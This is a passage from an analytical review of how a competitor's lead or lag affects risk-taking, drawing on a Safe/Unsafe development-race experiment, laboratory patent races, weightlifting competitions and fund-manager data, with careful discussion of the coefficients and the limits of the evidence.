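The 3 appears because an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, an unsafe developer wins three times as much as a safe one before setbacks. When s is 1.5, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers become unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe. Han and colleagues find the same pattern when a setback also harms rivals. None of their three strategies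 depends on the gap, so the model can't be used to predict how leaders and laggards differ.

It does suggest that people should behave very differently at 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered that prediction (recorded it publicly before collecting the data), along with a second one, that a person's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices among six coin-flip gambles did not predict how they raced.

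The lack of a difference is surprising because the payoffs changed so much. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player can match it in every round and tie. Alternatively, the player can choose Safe once, match the rival from then on, and lose by half a step. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, the rules imply these expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Tie with the rival | Stay half a step behind |
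|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 16.6 |

At 90%, the player who stays behind even does better than the winner, who expects only 11.8 because a setback will probably take away the prize. Participants who reasoned like the racers in the models would have noticed that they could do better by losing.

People did respond to a much lower risk. The 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One of their figure captions reverses the direction of the effect, but their table of averages is clear.) They also fitted a version of the evolutionary model to the results. In the best fit, when a simulated player compares its strategy with one that earns 10 units more, it switches only 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

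### What being ahead changed

The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran because they had found nothing in the planned tests. They estimated how a player's choice depended on the lead, both players' previous moves and several personal characteristics. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. The coefficient was −0.296 (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for the player's first-round choice and −0.238 (p = 0.113) when it did not. Only the first estimate is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only just.

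A coefficient of −0.296 means that each extra step of lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, which would reduce a 58% chance to about 51%. But the effect depended on what had happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the same version gives these results:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
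| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

The difference between the first and third rows comes from an interaction of 0.466 (p = 0.011), for which the evidence is stronger than for the effect in the first row. Being ahead did not restrain players who had just chosen Unsafe, and may have encouraged them. When these interactions are left out, the single coefficient on the lead is slightly positive (0.065, or 0.106 without the first-round choice) and not significant in either case.

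A player in this game can take the lead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. Each Unsafe choice gains half a step on a rival who chooses Safe, so a player who is one step ahead must have chosen Unsafe exactly two more times. People inclined to choose Unsafe therefore end up ahead, which could hide a real tendency for leaders to relax. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but this follows from the rules and isn't evidence of how people react to winning.

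The rival's last move predicted choices better than the gap did. In both versions, players who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Even this association may partly reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to be unsafe from the start. In a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient on the rival's last move falls from about 0.6 to 0.28 (p = 0.057).

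The experiment gives some support to the idea that a cautious player becomes less cautious after falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates are associations rather than causal effects, so it would be too strong to say that falling behind drives the change. The experiment also cannot show that fear was responsible, because the payoffs alone gave laggards a reason to be unsafe. With a maximum risk of 90% and nine rounds, one more Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to a winner's chance of a setback. A leader with about 115 units at stake would therefore lose an expected 11.5 units to gain 1.4, while a laggard with no hope of winning would gain the 1.4 with no expected loss.

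A shared risk might not change this much. If either player's Unsafe choices could wipe out both players' earnings, a hopeless laggard expecting to finish with 15 units would lose about 1.5 by choosing Unsafe once more, almost exactly what they would gain. The leader would still lose 11.5. As in the one-shot models, the racer with less to lose would have less reason to be careful, but nobody in this experiment faced that choice.

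There is also evidence that being behind increases risk-taking even without a race. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, describe an experiment by Schwerter in which people took more risk with their own money after seeing a peer receive higher earnings. The peer's earnings were fixed in advance, so the two were not competing. A laggard in a real race may therefore take more risk than its chance of winning would justify.

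### Effort in laboratory patent races

Giving some players a head start lets an experimenter separate the effect of a lead from the character of people who build leads. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, did this with 94 people in 470 races. The first player to collect 16 points won 20 units. In each round, players could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8, and each received a bonus point if both players bought at least one. Players who started ahead in one race started behind in the next.

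As in Fudenberg and colleagues' race with steps, level players should both buy two points in every round, while a laggard two points behind should quit and let the leader buy one at a time. The players bought these average amounts per round:

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order is the one that the theory predicts, and players with a head start won about 95% of the time. But leaders spent more than they needed to, and laggards often kept paying for a race they were almost sure to lose. (The averages include rounds with a gap of one point, where the theory allows the laggard to continue.)

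Some of the laggards' discouragement seems to come with practice. In sessions that began with the short races, laggards bought an average of 0.97 points per round in the first half and 0.59 in the second. In sessions that began with the long races, their average fell from 1.10 to 0.95. Countries or companies in a one-time race would not get this practice, so a laggard with no hope of winning might stay in longer than the theory suggests.

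Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, found even less discouragement. He tested the multi-stage race of Harris and Vickers, in which luck affects progress and the leader is predicted to invest more than the laggard. Leaders did not invest more than laggards, except possibly those far behind. A wider gap also did not bring the race close to a monopoly, in which only one player invests. Level players invested more as they neared the end, as predicted, but Zizzo suspected that this was part of a more general tendency to invest more after making progress.

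Zizzo's results may differ from Kassab and Xie's because of luck. In Kassab and Xie's game, players are certain to get every point they pay for, so a laggard can see that it will not catch up unless the leader slows down. When progress is uncertain, a laggard can hope for a run of good luck. The theory accounts for that possibility and still predicts that laggards will cut back, so Zizzo's players were either too optimistic or too reluctant to give up.

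Breitmoser and colleagues ran an experiment on endless races for a series of prizes. The players' behaviour depended much less on the exact conditions than the theory predicted, and in most versions of the race one player settled into a lasting lead. Investment was highest when the rivals were close, with no sign of the peak at a wider gap that Hörner's model allows. Breitmoser and colleagues could explain most of the results by assuming that players make mistakes, but make them less often when the loss in payoff would be larger.

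The value of a tie also affects how hard people work to reach one. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) paid a leader a fixed income and a laggard nothing, and varied the income of players who were level. In one version, two level players split an amount equal to a leader's income. In another they split half that amount, and in the toughest they earned nothing.

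Tied players invested more when a tie paid less, because they had more to gain from taking the lead. Laggards invested less, because catching up would bring them a smaller reward. Their investment fell more when each round had an 80% chance of being the last than when it had a 10% chance, because they were unlikely to have time to take the lead after catching up. The best-of-three race discourages its laggard for a similar reason.

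According to Kassab and Xie, Silipo (2005) let players in a similar patent race choose between joint and independent research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started with a gap, but they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that agreements need a medium-sized gap, because Silipo's players were sharing the work of reaching the prize, whereas the laggard in Stafford and Trager's deal gives up its chance of winning.

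All of these patent-race experiments measure private spending. They can test whether a gap discourages the player who is behind from investing, but they don't let that player catch up by endangering others.

### Gambling by weightlifters and fund managers

Sports offer a better test of risk-taking, because the rewards are large and the competitors are experienced. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 41,550 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announced weight therefore shows how much risk the lifter chose, separately from whether the lift succeeded.

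Lifters' risk-taking, measured by the weights they announced, increased from first place to sixth and then decreased further down the ranking. In sixth place, a lifter announced about 1.8 kg more than when in first place, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Beyond 17th place, announced weights were not significantly different from the leader's.

The pattern resembles the model's with one round left, and is the best field evidence for a non-monotonic effect of position. But rank is only a rough measure of the gap, because the lifter in sixth place may be 2 kg or 20 kg behind. The top three also win medals, so a lifter in sixth place may be gambling for bronze rather than trying to catch the leader.

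Lifters far down the ranking may have stopped gambling because they had little left to win. This is reassuring about technology races only if a competitor far behind would also have no hope of winning. A failed lift also harms only the lifter, so the study cannot show whether someone in sixth place would accept a danger to the whole field.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that a lifter in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to succeed with a given weight than the same lifter in first place. They think the most likely explanation is that leaders perform worse under pressure. Most race models leave this effect out. If engineers react the same way, a leader could become more accident-prone without choosing to take more risk.

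The evidence from bench-press competitions is less clear. Nishihata and Otani used a database whose largest category has about 176,000 lifters, most of whom competed for no prize money. Lifters attempted heavier weights when a rival threatened to pass them and when they had a chance to pass a rival. Those defending their place were slightly more likely to succeed, while those trying to move up were less likely to, especially on the final attempt.

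A leader with a close rival therefore takes more risk too, as in the one-round model at a gap of 1. Genakos and Pagliero find that, among competitors near the top, those in first place are the most cautious, but this is an average over leads of every size, so the two studies can both be right. Nishihata and Otani simulate competitions without pressure from rivals and find that many lifters would choose lighter weights, although here too the lifter bears the risk alone.

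Nieken and Sliwka tested their model of correlated bets in a laboratory tournament. According to Nishihata and Otani's summary, the correlation affected the risks that both leading and trailing players chose.

Results from team sports conflict. Genakos and Pagliero cite Grund and Gürtler's finding that losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports no support for the prediction that professional teams take more risk in the final stage when they are behind. It also finds no support for the prediction that an early win makes the leader try harder, which is the mechanism behind the leader's greater effort in the best-of-three race. If teams with clear incentives do not always follow either pattern, laboratories and governments may not either.

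Several of the gambling models were originally about fund managers, and they disagree about whether the leader or the laggard takes more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997), both cited by Genakos and Pagliero, found that funds with relatively poor results at mid-year became more volatile afterwards. This fits the prediction from sport that the laggard takes more risk, although volatility measures how much a fund's results varied and is only indirect evidence of what its manager intended. The managers were also risking other people's savings, so most of the losses from a failed gamble fell on their investors rather than on the rival fund.
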